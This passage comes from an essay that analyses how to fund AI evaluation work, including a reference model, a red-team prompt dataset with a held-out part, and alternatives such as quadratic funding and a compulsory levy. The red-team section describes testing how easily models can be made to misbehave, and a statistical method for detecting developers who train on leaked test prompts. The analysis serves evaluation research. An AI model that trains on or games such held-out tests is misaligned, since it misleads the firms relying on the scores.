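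A thousand chips would supply 2 million chip-hours in about 12 weeks, but leaving them idle for a week while waiting for the cash would waste $336,000 of computing. The computing donors should therefore keep using their chips until the cash arrives, then have 60 days to make them available. The 5% refund bonus, worth at most $200,000 in total to these donors, would cover the cost of planning for a project that never started.

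Paying a bonus to the other pledgers makes little sense because it would move money from one foundation to another, and a government agency might struggle to explain why it had taken money from a failed charity campaign. An American agency also generally cannot commit money before Congress has appropriated it, and many appropriations lapse at the end of September. A campaign that opened in April and closed on 15 September would fall within one budget year in both Britain and the United States.

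Foundations can still free ride if they expect a wealthy donor to step in or the organiser to settle for a smaller model. A research plan that needs 32 billion parameters would at least rule out the smaller model.

I worry less about shirking here than with the evaluation suite, because anyone can check whether the weights, data and checkpoints are online. The larger danger is that the team will leave after the pledges arrive, as several of Ai2's leaders did. The trustee could first release $1 million and 200,000 chip-hours, together worth $1.4 million, for a small trial model. The trustee would pay for the main run only if the trial worked and most of the engineers named in the contract were still there. Otherwise, it would return the remaining $7.6 million in cash and computing.

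Funders have less to gain from influencing a reference model than from influencing a test, since the model isn't used to grade anyone. But a lab that donated computing might ask to see checkpoints early, or press for training data that suited its own research. Releasing everything to everyone on the same day would prevent early access. To limit a lab's influence over the training data, the organiser could publish the data plan before taking pledges and let only the outside reviewers approve changes.

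### A red-team dataset with a held-out part

Banks, hospitals and software companies that build on other firms' models need to know how easily users can make those models misbehave. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier should know who tested it, which safeguards the tests covered and what they left out. There are many such firms, and their interests differ from those of the labs whose models they buy. They would make poor pledgers for a wholly open dataset, because each could free ride on the others' pledges.

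The organiser can get around this by holding back part of the dataset for payers. The dataset would begin with 8,000 public prompts and 4,000 held-out ones. After six months, the organiser would start writing 1,000 new held-out prompts every quarter and publishing the oldest 1,000. After two years, 14,000 of the 18,000 prompts would be public. If each prompt took a tester two hours at $60 an hour, writing all 18,000 would cost $2.16 million. Running the tests would cost $1 million, secure storage and checks for leaks would cost $340,000, and the remaining $500,000 would be a reserve.

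Suppose the public prompts are worth $60,000 to a firm over two years and access to the held-out tests is worth another $130,000. The price is $100,000.

| Other firms that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Exactly 39 | $90,000 | 0 |
| 38 or fewer | $5,000 | 0 |

Pledging is the better choice in every row, so this is a dominant assurance contract even though it doesn't need everyone to join. It works because the held-out tests alone are worth more than the price. If they were worth only $80,000, a firm that expected 40 others to pledge would gain $40,000 by joining and $60,000 by staying out, so it would have a reason to free ride.

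Success then depends on how many firms value the held-out tests above the price. Suppose the organiser approaches 100 firms and needs 40. If each firm has a 50% chance of valuing the tests that highly, the contract succeeds 98% of the time. At 40% it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 30% only 2%. The organiser would gain more from a few dozen honest conversations before the launch than from offering a larger bonus.

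The organiser should pay this bonus from its own funds, because a bonus it chooses freely can be a sign of quality. It would owe at most $195,000, to 39 firms. If each firm had a 40% chance of pledging, the expected payment would be about $83,000, which a small nonprofit might afford once.

The organiser must keep the held-out prompts secret from the payers as well as from the public. A firm would give the organiser access to the model it was thinking of using and receive a score and a description of the faults, but never the prompts. The prompts could still leak, because when the organiser tests a model over the internet, the company running the model receives every prompt. The company can promise not to keep them, but the organiser cannot easily verify that.

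The organiser could look for evidence of training instead. Each time it wrote a batch of prompts, it would pick some at random and leave them unused for a year. Suppose a model then refused 95% of 1,000 prompts it had been tested on before and 90% of 1,000 unused ones from the same batches. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, though a gap of one percentage point easily could. A general improvement in safety would have raised both scores, so the most likely explanation would be that the developer had trained on the prompts used in earlier tests.

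The writers may be tempted to reword old attacks because they know few people will see the held-out prompts. Paying only for prompts that fool a leading model would discourage that, but it would make payment depend on findings, which the AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out for good reason. It would be better for outside reviewers to read a random sample from each batch before the trustee released the quarter's money.

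Publishing the older prompts could also help attackers. The organiser could give developers 90 days to fix the faults before publication, and permanently withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon. Competition law is a smaller worry than for the labs, because most of the 40 firms would not compete with one another. Each firm should still decide alone which model to buy, because an agreement to drop a supplier that scored badly could look like a boycott.

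Under this design, the best tests are never open while they are new. Academics who cannot pay would work with prompts that were up to a year old at release, and developers might already have trained on them. This is a serious loss for research on new attacks, though old prompts remain useful for studying why attacks work.

### Other ways to pay for the suite

The evaluation suite is the best example for comparing an assurance contract with the alternatives, because each of the six labs could afford any of these options.

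| Way of paying | Labs pay | Sponsor pays | If one lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | $12 million | Nothing, if it succeeds | There is no suite |
| Plain grant | Nothing | $12 million | Nothing changes |
| Membership fee | $12 million | Nothing | The budget falls by $2 million |
| Quadratic funding | $2 million | $10 million | The budget falls by $3.7 million |
| Compulsory levy | $12 million | Nothing | The lab breaks the law |

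A plain grant is the simplest option, and it needs no threats or bonuses. If a philanthropist is willing to pay $12 million and has no better use for it, the suite will exist sooner and the labs will have less influence over it. But the labs would have paid for some of the tools themselves, and the $12 million could have gone to something they would never fund.

A membership fee of $500,000 a year from each lab would raise as much over four years as the contract. It suits upkeep because the organiser can shrink the programme when a member leaves, without having to threaten to close it. But the programme could continue without any one member. A lab that left would save $500,000 a year and lose only the few tests its fee had paid for, so a selfish lab would leave. Members of the Agentic AI Foundation have a commercial reason to stay that labs funding a safety test would lack.

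Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed quadratic funding as a scheme for matching small donations. A sponsor tops up the total until it equals the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots. If six labs gave $333,333 each, the total would be $12 million, of which the sponsor would supply $10 million. Each lab's gift would add $3.7 million to the budget, or $11 for every dollar given, which is a strong incentive to give.

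The formula also gives donors a reason to cheat by splitting their contributions. If one lab split its $333,333 equally among ten subsidiaries, the total would rise from $12 million to about $22 million, with the sponsor paying the difference. Even 10,000 people giving 12 cents each would bring the total to $12 million. A sponsor would have to verify every donor's identity and cap its own contribution. Quadratic funding therefore suits a sponsor who already intends to spend the money and wants a crowd's help choosing among many small tools. It is an expensive way to collect $2 million for a single suite with six known users.

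A compulsory levy deals with free riding most directly. The suite needs an average of $3 million a year, which a levy of 0.01% would raise if the labs paying it had combined revenue of $30 billion. A levy based on revenue would also cost small developers less. Desai warns that audits could become too expensive for them, and an equal pledge of $2 million certainly would be.

The board that writes American accounting standards once relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced those contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, to make the board less dependent on the people who had to follow its rules. AI evaluation has a similar problem, because the users who can afford to pay for a common standard also have an interest in what it contains.

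A levy would require legislation, however, and Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that President Trump continues to oppose. If California or another government made audits mandatory, it could attach a fee to them that would pay for upkeep every year without new pledges. An assurance contract could get the suite built sooner, but labs that expected a levy within a year or two would have less reason to pledge now, unless the law gave them credit for earlier payments.
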